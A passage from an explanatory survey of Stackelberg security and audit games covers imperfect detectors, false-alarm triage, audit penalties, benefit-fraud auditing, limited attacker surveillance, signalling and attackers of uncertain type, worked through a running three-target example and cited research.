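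According to the paper, the trade-off between baseline audits and suspicion disappears with deposits of about 120 periods' pay, which is closer to the deposits in real services. The fall from 0.370 to 0.145 therefore illustrates how past signals could replace routine audits, but it is weak evidence for the size of the saving in practice.

### Units, fines and costs to other people

Losses and monitoring can be added into a total cost only if they have the same unit. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) uses a test game about wildlife patrols in which an elephant is worth 2,350 dollars to a poacher, roughly the black-market price of two tusks. It is worth 22,966 dollars to the defender, the estimated income from tourism in one year. A park that counted tourism over the animal's whole life, or valued the species for its own sake, would use a much higher figure. This would not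 change the deterrence budget, which depends only on the poacher's payoffs, but it would raise the amount the park should be willing to spend on patrols.

Income from fines is a particularly misleading measure of success. In the model of Jalota and colleagues, an authority that wants to maximize revenue raises coverage only to the threshold, so that people keep breaking the rules and paying fines. An authority that wants to prevent violations aims for the same threshold but hopes that people will stop, which would reduce income from fines to zero. In their case study of parking at Stanford University, they instead look at income from permits, which they estimate better enforcement would raise by about 2%.

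Monitoring also burdens people who are not attacking anything. Passengers wait in security queues, employees work around strict computer settings, and cameras record everyone who walks past. Some models can account for these burdens. Letchford and Vorobeychik include inconvenience and lost productivity in the cost of a configuration, and Varshney and Wu suggest that an operator could include the delay each boundary adds to network traffic. Neither paper measures these burdens in a real system.

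Shang and colleagues calculate how much an honest newcomer could lose to penalties. With their suggested settings, the newcomer would lose at most 43% of the deposit over the first 200 periods if every audit wrongly found cheating, and proportionally less if only some did. The auditor's cost in their model is the audit rate alone, so a scheme that put more honest providers at risk would not have a higher measured cost.

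None of these models has a term for privacy. An analyst could add the loss of privacy, along with delay, to the price of coverage if someone were willing to put a figure on it. Suppose monitoring A, B and C costs an agency 3 per unit and costs the public another 1 in delay and intrusion. If the agency counted only its own expenses, it would choose full deterrence with a budget of 1.75. At the full price of 4, a budget of 0.9 is cheaper, with a total of 6.6 instead of 7. The smaller budget spares the public some monitoring but allows an attack on C, so the agency would also have to ask who bears the loss.

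## Imperfect monitors, audits and penalties

The basic model assumes that a monitor catches every attack it examines. In practice a guard can overlook a weapon in a bag, and a software detector can mistake a slow attack for normal traffic. The *detection rate* is the probability that a monitor recognises an attack it actually examines. If the defender examines a share *e* of the activity at a deployment, and the detection rate there is *d*, then

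coverage = *e* × *d*

The attacker cares only about coverage, so each deployment still needs the same coverage as before. But to achieve coverage *c*, the defender must now examine a share *c*/*d* of the activity, and coverage can never exceed *d*.

### A ceiling on coverage

Suppose monitors recognise every attack at A and C but only 60% of those at B. Even if the defender examines everything at B, the attacker's expected payoff there is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 6 = 1.2. Deterring him would require detecting attacks at B with probability 0.75, which is impossible at any budget because the monitors miss 40% of them.

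The weak detector also hurts a defender who never hoped to stop all attacks. With one monitor, the best policies are:

| Detection rate at B | Share examined at A, B and C | Attacker expects | He attacks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412, 0.529, 0.059 | 1.76 | C | 2.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.355, 0.645, 0 | 2.90 | A | 6.45 |

The defender can't make A and B as unattractive as C, because B now takes up so much of the monitor's time that doing so would require a budget of 1.23, up from 0.9. With a budget of 1.64, the defender can examine everything at B and hold the attacker's payoff to 1.2 at every target. The attacker then chooses C, and the defender loses 2.4. Further monitoring can't reduce this loss, because more coverage at C would drive the attacker to A or B, where the defender would lose at least 4.8.

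A second check can raise the maximum detection rate. If two reviewers make independent mistakes, together they catch 84% of attacks at B. The defender could then deter the attacker by checking everything at B once and 62.5% of it a second time, for a deterrence budget of 2.625 instead of 1.75. The gain is smaller if the second reviewer tends to miss the same attacks as the first.

### Unequal volumes and prices

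An auditor who reviews payments or log entries may face a few dozen items a day at one deployment and thousands at another, and some items take longer to check. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of items at deployment *i* and *k*ᵢ the price of examining one of them. The budget constraint becomes

*k*₁*n*₁*c*₁/*d*₁ + *k*₂*n*₂*c*₂/*d*₂ + … ≤ *M*

where *M* is the total the defender can spend. Liu and Shen (2026), in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, use a constraint of this kind, with a separate price for auditing each deployment.

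The best policy still makes the attacker indifferent across the attack set, but some deployments are now much more expensive to make unattractive. In this example the price is the reviewer's time:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per day | 100 | 40 | 600 |
| Minutes per item | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Minutes needed to lower the attacker's payoff by 1 | 15 | 41.7 | 150 |

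With 300 minutes a day, the reviewers should examine 40% of the items at A, 85% at B and 1.6% at C, which is about ten of C's 600 items. The attacker strikes C, and the expected loss is 2.95. If the reviewers examined the same share of items everywhere, they would examine 27%, the attacker would strike B, and the expected loss would be 10.0.

This calculation treats an attack as a single item that looks like any other until someone examines it. If reviewers can tell in advance which items are more suspicious, they can do better than sampling at random.

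### False alarms and limited reviewers

Many organisations use software to scan everything and send only suspicious items to human reviewers. Each *false alarm*, an alarm about harmless activity, takes up reviewers' time, so a detector that catches more attacks can protect a deployment less if it also raises more false alarms.

Suppose a detector scans the 600 items at C and has two settings. Reviewers choose alarms at random and recognise any attack they look at. Leaving aside the one alarm that the attack itself might cause, the coverage is:

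| Setting | Detection rate | False alarms per day | Coverage with 12 reviews | Coverage with 60 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.9 | 60 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Strict | 0.6 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With 12 reviews a day, the sensitive setting gives less than a third of the strict setting's coverage, because reviewers reach only one in five of its alarms. An agency that buys a better detector without hiring more reviewers may gain little, and it can't choose a setting without knowing how many alarms its staff can handle.

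### Choosing a detector's threshold

In *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection*, Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2019) study how a utility that monitors its water supply for poison should set its alarm threshold. The detector compares each sensor reading with a prediction, keeps a running total of the differences, and raises an alarm when the total passes the threshold. A lower threshold detects attacks sooner but causes more false alarms.

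The defender sets a threshold for each ten-minute step of the day. The attacker knows all of them and chooses when to start and how strong a contamination to use. Strong contamination does more damage per step, but the detector notices it sooner. The attacker's payoff is the damage done before detection, and the defender's loss is

damage before detection + cost of investigating false alarms + cost of changing thresholds

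The last term is there because staff have to reconfigure the detector at each change. The method for minimising the loss resembles the one for dividing coverage:

1. Set a limit on the damage any attack may do.
2. Find the cheapest thresholds that keep every possible attack within the limit, working backwards from the end of the day. At each step, the calculation only has to keep track of how long ago an undetected attack of each type could have started.
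3. Repeat this for every amount of damage an attack could do, and choose the limit with the lowest total loss.

The computing time grows moderately with the length of the day but very quickly with the number of attack types.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the method on six weeks of water-quality readings from an American utility, with simulated contamination at six strengths. They assumed that damage rises with demand for water, and they set the cost of a false alarm at 10 and of a threshold change at 1.

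| | Best fixed threshold | Best changing thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.4 to 16.4 |
| Strength of the attacker's best attack | 4 | 5 |
| Steps until detection | 6 | 4 |
| Damage | 144 | 120 |
| Total loss | 222.45 | 187.72 |

The changing thresholds lower the loss by 16%. The detector is most sensitive when demand is high, and the operator tolerates slower detection when an attack would do little harm. Against the fixed threshold, the attacker does best with a contamination of strength 4, because the detector would catch the strongest contamination too soon. Over 42 simulated days, the average loss under the changing thresholds was about 4% above the calculated value. If changing the threshold cost 13.5 or more, the operator would do best to keep one threshold all day.

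Pipes also burst by accident, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared thresholds designed for attacks alone with thresholds designed for a mixture of attacks and random faults. Against the mixture, the attack-only thresholds did almost as well as those designed for it, but the mixture thresholds did much worse against attacks alone. They explain that the attack-only thresholds are lax only when a fault would do little damage. Part of the gap may come from how they define the mixture, which gives attack damage half weight but false alarms full weight and so favours a less sensitive detector.

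This model counts false alarms as a loss to the defender but sets no limit on how many the staff can investigate. It also treats the delay before detection as fixed for each threshold and attack strength, although the researchers obtained each value by averaging 1,000 simulations. An attack that goes undetected for longer than average could do more damage than the table shows.

### Deciding which alarms to review first

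When there are more alarms than reviewers can handle, the order of review becomes part of the monitoring policy. Many organisations would naturally start with the most serious kind of alarm. An attacker who knows this can choose an attack that raises only low-priority alarms, which nobody will review.

Suppose targets A, B and C each produce ten alarms a day, a detector flags every attack, and reviewers can clear ten alarms a day. If they always start with A, they never get to B or C, so the attacker strikes B, where he gains 6 and the defender loses 12. With the same workload, the reviewers could instead choose at random each day, starting with A 43% of the time and B 57%. The attacker's expected gain is then 1.43 at either A or B, so he strikes C, where he gains 2 and the defender loses 3.

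As with patrols, the defender gains by choosing the order of alarms at random, but this can be awkward. Ten kinds of alarm can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and a supervisor may find it hard to justify leaving the most serious alarms until last on a given day.

#### A cheap look before the audit

Reviewers can also use a quick first look to decide what to audit fully. In Liu and Shen's model, the defender has one budget for initial investigations, such as interviewing an employee or skimming the accounts, and another for audits. The defender announces a policy for each, the attacker picks a deployment, and the investigations then produce clues. An investigation can miss an attack or turn up a clue where nothing is wrong, but clues are more likely where an attack has taken place.

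Investigating before auditing can reduce audits of unattacked deployments without reducing coverage, the probability that an attacked deployment is audited. Suppose a deployment needs coverage of 0.5, and an investigation produces a clue with probability 0.8 after an attack and 0.2 otherwise. Without investigations, the defender has to audit the deployment half the time. The defender can instead investigate 62.5% of the time and audit only after a clue. An attacked deployment is still audited with probability 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, but an unattacked one is audited with probability 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125, a quarter as often as before.

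The attacker can strike only one deployment, so in the basic model the defender spends most of the audit budget on deployments where nothing has happened. Investigations reduce this spending without changing the threat to the attacker. Liu and Shen prove that the defender does not need to investigate the deployment the attacker will choose, because the clues would save nothing there.

In principle, the decision to audit one deployment could depend on the clues from all the others, but with 50 deployments there are about 10¹⁵ combinations of clues. Liu and Shen therefore look for the best policy in which each audit decision depends only on the clue from that deployment, though a policy that combined clues might do better. They show that such a policy can always audit after a clue, and may also audit some deployments without one. They find the best one by searching for the lowest attacker payoff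 that the audit budget allows, as in the basic model.

Tests of the method used randomly generated games, usually with 30 to 50 deployments. Even small investigation budgets improved the defender's payoff considerably. Without investigations, the defender would have had to increase the audit budget by more than the investigations cost to get the same payoff, at every level of accuracy tested. Investigating a deployment never cost more than auditing it in these tests, so the result applies only where investigations are cheap and informative.

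The model assumes that the audit budget is an average, so on a day with many false clues, an organisation with a fixed number of auditors could face more audits than its staff can carry out. It also assumes that the attacker chooses only where to strike and can't hide his traces. If he could lower the chance of a clue from 0.8 to 0.2, the same policy would give coverage of only 0.125.

### Audit games: choosing the penalty as well

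So far the attacker's loss when caught has been a fixed number. A hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without permission can also decide how severely to punish them. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, add this choice to the security game. The defender commits to an audit probability for each deployment and to a penalty *y*, which is the same everywhere. If *c* is the probability of an audit, the attacker expects

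*c* (*U*ᶜ − *y*) + (1 − *c*) *U*ᵘ

The defender receives the usual payoff minus *ay*, where *y* is the size of the penalty and *a* is the defender's loss per unit of penalty. Blocki and colleagues argue that an employer should be able to publish its audit rule, as cryptographers publish their algorithms, because security shouldn't depend on keeping the method secret.

#### Why punishment has a cost

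The defender loses *ay* whether or not anyone breaks the rules. Blocki and colleagues have in mind a workplace where heavy penalties make people afraid and less productive. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014) add that an employer who suspends offenders has to keep spare staff ready. They also consider losses that arise only when the employer punishes someone, such as the time it takes to replace a dismissed employee.

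The distinction matters because a penalty that deters everyone is never imposed. If the defender incurred a cost only when imposing a penalty, it could threaten an enormous one at no cost. The standing cost *ay* stops the defender from raising the penalty without limit.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose the defender has one auditor, every audit detects an attack, and the attacker can stay away. The penalty *y* comes on top of what he already loses when caught, and each unit costs the defender 0.3:

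| Extra penalty | Attacker's best payoff | Loss from the attack | Cost of the penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.82 | 0 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 2.55 | 0.90 | 3.45 |
| just below 6.2 | just above 0 | 2.41 | 1.86 | 4.27 |
| 6.2 | 0 (he stays away) | 0 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0 (he stays away) | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Here a moderate penalty is worse for the defender than none, because the attacker still strikes C and the penalty costs more than it saves. At a penalty of about 6.2, one auditor is enough to deter him everywhere, and the loss from attacks disappears. If a unit of penalty cost more than about 0.45, the defender would do best with no extra penalty.

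#### Finding the best combination

For any fixed penalty, the problem is a linear program, but not when the defender chooses both the penalty and the audit probability, because the attacker's payoff contains their product. A search that moved the penalty in whichever direction lowered the total cost could also get stuck. In the table, it would stop at a penalty of zero and never find 6.2.

In the best solution with a positive penalty, as in the basic model, every deployment either gets no audits or is exactly as attractive to the attacker as the one he strikes. The 2013 algorithm sorts the deployments and tries each possible cutoff between audited and unaudited ones. For each cutoff, the penalty determines all the audit probabilities, so it is the only unknown. The algorithm then finds the best penalty by computing the roots of a polynomial, which can be done to any desired accuracy.

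The second paper allows several auditors, each able to audit only some of the deployments. A manager might check only the people who report to her, and a privacy specialist might not be able to audit the accounts. If only two auditors can examine a group of five deployments, the coverages of those five can add up to at most 2. Blocki and colleagues prove that if a policy meets all conditions of this kind, the auditors can carry it out. In the worst case there are too many conditions to list, but there are few if the deployments fall into a handful of types or each manager has a separate team.

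They also use a simpler method, which solves the linear program for a series of closely spaced penalties and keeps the best result. They consider this reasonable because nobody knows the payoffs precisely. With 200 deployments and 100 auditors, it took 81 minutes, compared with 234 when the program tracked each auditor separately.

If the defender can set a different penalty at each deployment, the best penalty at the deployment the attacker strikes is always zero, because a penalty there would cost money and make him more likely to attack somewhere worse for the defender.

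### Could a very large penalty replace monitoring?

An extra penalty *y* lowers the coverage needed for deterrence from *g*/(*g* + *f*) to *g*/(*g* + *f* + *y*), where *g* is the attacker's gain and *f* is his existing loss when caught. The required coverage approaches zero as *y* grows. For A, B and C, an extra penalty of 1,000 would cut the deterrence budget from 1.75 to 0.018, or one monitor on about one day in 56. Penalties can also compensate for a weak detector. With a detection rate of 0.6 at B, an extra penalty of 2 is enough to deter the attacker if the defender examines everything there.

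This argument has limits in the models, because in an audit game each unit of penalty also lowers the defender's own payoff by an amount *a*. If *a* is 0.3, a penalty of 1,000 lowers it by 300, far more than the defender could lose in any attack. The result depends on the value of *a*, which neither paper estimates for a real organisation. The experiments in the second paper set it at 0.01, on a scale where payoffs range from 0 to 1.

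The defender may also be unable to impose a very large penalty. Audit games cap the penalty, and in the market for AI models described earlier, a provider could lose no more than its deposit. *Designing the Game to Play* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2018) considers a pollution agency that must choose its fines from a range set by a higher authority. In the paper's model, the defender can change the attacker's gains as well as his penalties. The model limits these changes instead of assigning them a cost, because an agency may set its fines once and then face many attacks, which makes a cost per attack hard to determine.

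Shi and colleagues find that the defender should set the mildest possible penalty at the deployment where the defender would prefer an attack, and the harshest at all the others. Suppose the defender can add up to 3 to the penalty at each of A, B and C and still has one monitor, which is too little to deter every attack. Adding 3 everywhere leaves a loss of 2.55. Adding it only at A and B reduces the loss to 2.44, because the attacker then accepts more coverage at C before switching to another deployment. If the defender can change the payoffs only slightly and all changes cost the same, the defender needs to change them only at the deployment under attack and at most one other.

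All these models are also limited by their assumption that audits never find a violation where there was none. If one audit in a thousand wrongly accused an honest employee, a penalty of 1,000 would mean that honest employees lost an average of 1 per audit. Smaller penalties with more frequent audits would reduce the harm from each false accusation but create more chances for one. To balance these effects, an organisation would need to know its rate of false accusations after any appeals.

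### One auditor and many people

In the games above, a single attacker chooses among deployments, but a benefits office or a tax authority deals with many people at once, each of whom may lie. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with countable assets below 2,000 dollars. The agency can't verify every claim, so it must decide how often to audit each kind.

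In this model, each person belongs to a category that only they know. They report a category and receive the payment set for it. The agency commits to an audit probability for each reported category, and an audit always reveals a false report. The penalty for a false report is at least as large as the payment, so nobody would lie if an audit were certain.

To hold the value of a false report to *u*, the agency must audit that category with probability

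(payment − *u*) / penalty

This is the coverage formula, with the payment as the liar's gain and the penalty as the difference an audit makes. People tell the truth if their honest payment is above the best value of lying, and lie if it is below. Liars choose only reports with the highest value, which correspond to the attack set.

#### When people break ties against the auditor

Das and colleagues reverse the usual tie rule by assuming that people who are indifferent between several reports make the one that is worst for the agency. Suppose half the applicants are due a payment of 1 and half a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. Someone due 1 expects 2 − 4*p* from lying, where *p* is the audit probability, so they are indifferent between lying and telling the truth when *p* is 1/4.

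In the paper's numerical version, the agency's payoff is close to 1.875 if *p* is slightly above 1/4 but only 0.25 if *p* is exactly 1/4, so there is no best policy, as under the "weak" equilibrium described earlier. Das and colleagues therefore look for a policy whose payoff is within any chosen distance of the highest payoff. Their algorithm checks only policies that lie just to one side of a tie, and its computing time grows with the square of the number of categories.

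The best policy may leave many people lying. If nearly everyone is entitled to the highest payment, auditing the honest claims to catch a few false ones costs more than it saves. An agency that maximises its own payoff audits more than one that maximises the welfare of everyone involved, because a false claim costs the agency the extra payment, but much of that is a transfer to the claimant and not a loss to overall welfare.

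#### Audit capacity that goes unused

A fixed audit budget creates a problem that doesn't arise with a single attacker: when more people lie at once, each is less likely to be audited. In the example, if everyone is honest, only half the applicants claim the higher payment. The agency audits just over a quarter of those claims, or about one in eight applicants. If everyone claims the higher payment, the same number of audits covers only about one claim in eight, which makes lying profitable.

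If the agency can audit at most 25% of applicants, universal lying is therefore always an equilibrium. With slightly more capacity, the agency can announce a rule that eliminates this equilibrium, and then use only about half of that capacity. If a manager cut the number of auditors because some were idle, mass fraud could become possible without any change in the audit rate for an individual claim.

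In this case, the agency adjusts its audit probabilities after seeing how many people make each claim. Das and colleagues show that adjusting them gives the agency no advantage when it pays for each audit instead of having a fixed budget, provided that penalties rise by no larger a proportion than payments from one category to the next.

#### Penalties that cost nothing

Das and colleagues also prove that raising the penalty never makes the agency or society worse off. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve the audit probability. People then behave as before and pay the same fines on average, while the agency spends less on audits. In simulations with three categories, audit probabilities fell steadily as the penalty rose, and both the agency's payoff and total welfare increased.

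This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agency pays nothing to impose a penalty and keeps the money, whereas in Blocki and colleagues' model every increase in the penalty lowers the defender's payoff. The second is that audits make no mistakes, so a higher penalty never falls on an honest applicant. Das and colleagues leave unreliable audits to future work. That case matters most in deciding how large a benefits office's penalty should be, because a wrong finding could take away someone's income.

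## When the policy is half seen, the attacker half known, or the promise in doubt

The defender expects to lose 2.82 under the best published policy for A, B and C. This assumes that the attacker knows the coverages exactly, that the defender knows what each attack is worth to the attacker, and that the attacker believes the defender will keep to the policy. When one of these assumptions fails, the loss can roughly double or hardly change.

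### An attacker who has watched for a few days

An, Kempe and colleagues (2012), in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, study an attacker who sees where the monitors are on a limited number of days. He starts with a belief about the policy, updates it after each observation, and then attacks wherever his expected payoff looks highest. With one monitor, three deployments and no initial leaning towards any of them, he estimates the coverage of a deployment as

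(days he saw the monitor there + 1) / (days he watched + 3)

If the attacker watches for one day and sees the monitor at A, he estimates the coverage at 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, so he attacks B. If he sees it at B or C, he attacks A. He never attacks C, the target the defender wants him to attack.

The table gives the defender's expected loss under the best published policy and under an alternative that gives A 0.45, B 0.55 and C nothing:

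| The attacker has watched for | Best published policy | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.79 | 5.46 |
| 100 days | about 5.4 | about 3.9 |
| 400 days | about 5.4 | about 3.1 |
| long enough to know the policy exactly | 2.82 | 3 |

Under the best published policy, the attacker's payoffs at the three deployments are exactly equal, so chance variation in his counts decides which one looks best to him. Watching longer barely changes this, and even after years he picks C only about one time in eight. The alternative policy makes C better for him than the other two by at least 0.4, a difference he eventually notices. Compared with the published policy, it lowers the defender's payoff by 0.18 if the attacker knows everything and raises it by much more if he doesn't.

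More observations can even make the attacker worse off. In an example from An and colleagues, a defender with one monitor protects two deployments worth 1 and 0.99 to both sides, and the attacker gets nothing if caught. After one observation, he always attacks the deployment where he didn't see the monitor, so the defender must split coverage almost evenly and expects to lose 0.497. After two observations, he has often seen the monitor once at each deployment. In that case he attacks the more valuable one, so the defender can cover it more heavily and expects to lose only 0.47.

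A defender who exploits such patterns has to know how long the attacker watches. An and colleagues tested the cost of a wrong guess in random games with five deployments, one monitor and payoffs between −100 and 100. These are the extra losses compared with a correct guess:

| The attacker watches for | Defender plans for 1 day | Defender plans for 10 days | Defender plans for full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
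| 1 day | 0 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 10 days | 41.0 | 0 | 26.2 |

Overestimating the attacker's knowledge usually hurt the defender less than underestimating it by the same amount. The experiments' default settings exaggerate how much the defender loses by planning for an attacker with full knowledge. In those settings, the attacker starts out believing that the defender treats all five deployments alike, and he holds this belief as firmly as if he had already watched for 55 days. Ten more days of watching hardly change his belief, and the defender knows all this. When An and colleagues gave the attacker a more accurate starting belief, the defender gained less from planning for limited surveillance.

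They also let the attacker choose how long to watch, at a fixed cost per observation, because surveillance delays the attack and may get him caught. Higher costs led him to watch less and left the defender better off.

*Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) proves that in zero-sum games, the policy designed for a fully informed attacker is almost optimal against one who gathers a reasonable number of observations. The result doesn't extend to A, B and C, where, unlike in a zero-sum game, the defender's loss depends on how the attacker breaks ties.

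### When the defender can't tell whether anyone is watching

Korzhyk and colleagues model a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can see the policy. Both sides know the probability that he can. The defender commits to a policy, and the attacker then responds, whether or not he has seen it. The solution is the Stackelberg equilibrium if he is certain to see the policy and a Nash equilibrium if he is certain not to. At probabilities in between, the best policy may belong to neither equilibrium. But if the Stackelberg policy is also a Nash policy, as it is whenever monitors can skip any stop and the attacker strikes once, it remains an equilibrium policy at every probability.

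In the earlier example with two tours, the best published policy is not a Nash policy, but even a small chance of surveillance can justify using it. Switching to the first tour every day would gain the defender 0.5 against an attacker who isn't watching and lose 11.5 against one who is. The published policy therefore remains an equilibrium in the larger game if there is at least a 1 in 24 chance that the attacker is watching.

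Korzhyk and colleagues leave open how to solve such games at a realistic scale. They suggest restricting the defender to a finite list of policies and applying standard methods, but this would be slow.

Economists have debated whether commitment is worth anything when the follower sees it imperfectly. Kyle Bagwell raised this doubt in 1995 about commitments to a pure strategy. Suppose the leader in Conitzer's small game commits to Down, and the follower misreads her choice one time in a hundred. If he is sure that she will play Down, he treats any sign of Up as a misreading and plays Right anyway. She can then play Up and get 3 instead of 2, so his certainty is mistaken. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, economists later showed that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy keeps her advantage.

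### Hiding monitors and revealing them selectively

A police force can hide some of its strength by using plainclothes officers. Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, describe a station that covers three districts and is equally likely to have one or two patrols on a given day. The station loses 12 from an unpatrolled attack in district A or B and 2 from one in district C, and the attacker gains the same amount. He gets nothing if he meets a patrol.

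| Patrols available | Loss if the station reveals its strength | Loss if it always shows one patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If the station reveals both patrols, it has to spread them over all three districts to hold down the attacker's payoff. If it reveals only one, the attacker can't tell a strong day, when there are two patrols, from a weak one. He therefore keeps attacking A or B, and on strong days both districts have a patrol.

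Guo, An and colleagues prove that hiding strength in this way never hurts the defender in a zero-sum game. In other games, the advantage can disappear. For example, if the station gained 8 from catching an attacker in district C, it would do better on strong days by revealing both patrols, because the attacker would then choose C and the station would expect to gain 0.5.

The defender can also reveal some information about the day's assignment just before an attack. In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (2015), Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues consider 20 identical flights and nine air marshals. If the attacked flight is unprotected, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 2; if it is protected, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. Each flight has a marshal with probability 0.45, so the attacker expects to gain 0.1 and attacks, and the defender expects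 to lose 0.65.

Now suppose the captain always announces a marshal when there is one, and also does so on 82% of flights without one. A passenger who hears the announcement knows that it is true half the time. His expected payoff from attacking is then zero, so he does not attack. He attacks only when there is no announcement, which happens on one flight in ten. The defender's expected loss falls to 0.2, while the attacker's expected gain is still 0.1.

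The same idea works for A, B and C with the best published coverages. Suppose the defender always gives a warning when a monitor is present, and otherwise bluffs just often enough that a warned attacker is willing to leave:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.412 | 0.529 | 0.059 |
| Chance of no warning | 0.176 | 0.294 | 0.882 |
| Attacker expects | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Defender's loss without warnings | 5.88 | 5.65 | 2.82 |
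| Defender's loss with warnings | 1.76 | 3.53 | 2.65 |

Warnings reduce the loss everywhere, and most at A, where the attacker's penalty for being caught is largest and a bluff is therefore most effective. Even if he breaks the tie against the defender, the loss falls from 5.88 to 3.53.

Warnings help in this way only if a successful attack matters more to the defender than to the attacker, relative to what each has at stake when a monitor catches the attacker. They achieve nothing in a zero-sum game. The attacker must also be able to leave unharmed after a warning and be unable to check whether it is true. Xu, Freeman and colleagues extend signalling to games in which either side has private information. In one version of their model, each type of attacker must prefer the message meant for him.

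#### Is the published policy the cautious choice?

Advocates of open policies often reply that secrets leak, so the defender should choose a policy that is safe even when the attacker sees it. This is right about the attacker's payoff. Under the best published policy for A, B and C, he can't expect more than 1.76, whatever he has seen. In a zero-sum game, the defender's expected loss has the same limit.

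In other games it has no such limit, and here it can reach 5.88. The *maximin policy* minimizes the worst possible loss. Here it assigns 0.455 to A, 0.545 to B and nothing to C, almost the same as the alternative in the surveillance table. The loss is 3 if the attacker knows the policy and never more than 5.45, so this policy is the more cautious choice for a defender who is unsure what the attacker has seen.

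### Attackers of unknown type

A defender usually knows less about the attacker's payoffs than about her own. Suppose she has two deployments and one monitor. An unmonitored attack on either deployment costs her 1, while the attacker gains 3 at deployment 1 or 1 at deployment 2. Neither side gains or loses from a monitored attack. Her best policy monitors deployment 1 with probability 3/4 and deployment 2 with probability 1/4. The attacker is then indifferent between the two, and if he attacks deployment 1, the defender loses 0.25 on average.

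Suppose this attacker turns up only 80% of the time, and the rest of the time the defender faces a second *type* of attacker, who has the opposite preferences and always strikes deployment 2. The same policy gives an average loss of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35, which is the best the defender can do. If the defender planned for a single attacker with average payoffs, deployment 1 would get coverage of 0.65 and the average loss would rise to 0.41. The loss is higher because that policy is designed to make the average attacker indifferent between the deployments, and no such attacker exists.

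Game theorists call this a *Bayesian* game. Early methods merged all the types into one attacker, whose strategy lists what each type would do. With ten deployments and six types, there are a million such lists. In 2008, Paruchuri and colleagues published a program called DOBSS (short for "Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver") that avoids the merger. It resembles ERASER, with these differences:

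- Each type has its own set of yes-or-no variables for where it attacks, and its own condition that the attack must be a best response.
- All types face the same monitoring policy.
- The program maximises the defender's average payoff, weighted by the probability of each type.
- It works with complete assignments of monitors, not with coverages.

In the example with six types, DOBSS needs 60 yes-or-no variables instead of a million. The last difference limits it to small games because the number of assignments grows so quickly. Korzhyk and colleagues add that the problem is NP-hard even after an analyst has listed every assignment, and that no fast method can guarantee a good approximation unless all NP-hard problems turn out to be easy.

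#### Ranges instead of probabilities

An expert may be able to say that an attack is worth between 2 and 4 to the attacker, but not how likely each value is. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all payoffs within such ranges.

In the game with two deployments, suppose the attacker's gain at deployment 1 lies between 2 and 4, and the defender assumes it is 3 and sets coverage of deployment 1 at 3/4. If the true gain is 2, the attacker expects 0.5 at deployment 1 and 0.75 at deployment 2, so he strikes deployment 2 and the defender's expected loss is 0.75. If the defender instead sets coverage of deployment 1 just below 2/3, every attacker in the range prefers deployment 1, and the defender's expected loss is slightly more than 1/3 whatever the attacker's true gain.

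| What the defender knows about the gain at deployment 1 | Coverage of deployment 1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| It is 3, and he breaks ties in her favour | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| It is between 2 and 4 | just below 2/3 | just over 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For larger games, the method picks a limit on the loss and checks whether the budget can guarantee it. Each deployment must either have enough coverage to keep the loss from an attack there within the limit, or be so unattractive that no attacker in the range would choose it. The method finds which option needs less coverage for each deployment, adds up the coverage, and then tries a higher or lower limit. It solved games with 10,000 deployments in half the time that an exact program needed for games with 300. The printed coverage formulas appear to contain a stray "1 −", which anyone implementing the method should check.

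Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich also tested ranges as a shortcut for games with known probability distributions. A policy that treated the average payoffs as certain did very poorly in every test. The range method matched or came close to the best existing methods and was much faster. However, the researchers used the range width that worked best in each test, and an agency would have to find a suitable width itself.

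### Learning from attacks

If attacks are frequent, the defender can learn the attacker's payoffs from where he strikes. In the game with two deployments, she could start with coverage of one half at deployment 1. If he attacks there, she raises it, and if he attacks deployment 2, she lowers it. If she moves to the midpoint of the remaining range each time, then after ten attacks she knows the coverage at which he switches targets to within 0.001.

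When there are many possible deployments, a careless search for the best policy could take an enormous number of attacks. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia's *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* gives a method that starts with no information about the attacker and needs only polynomially many attacks in the size of the problem. This could suit a park with regular poaching. An airport can't use it, because the defender learns only by being attacked.

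The method also assumes that the attacker's payoffs stay the same. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who must choose a policy in every round without assuming this. It judges her by *regret*, the difference between her total loss and what she would have lost by using the best single policy throughout, chosen with advance knowledge of which attackers would come. Her losses can still be high when regret is low, if even that policy would have done badly.

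#### An attacker who misleads the defender

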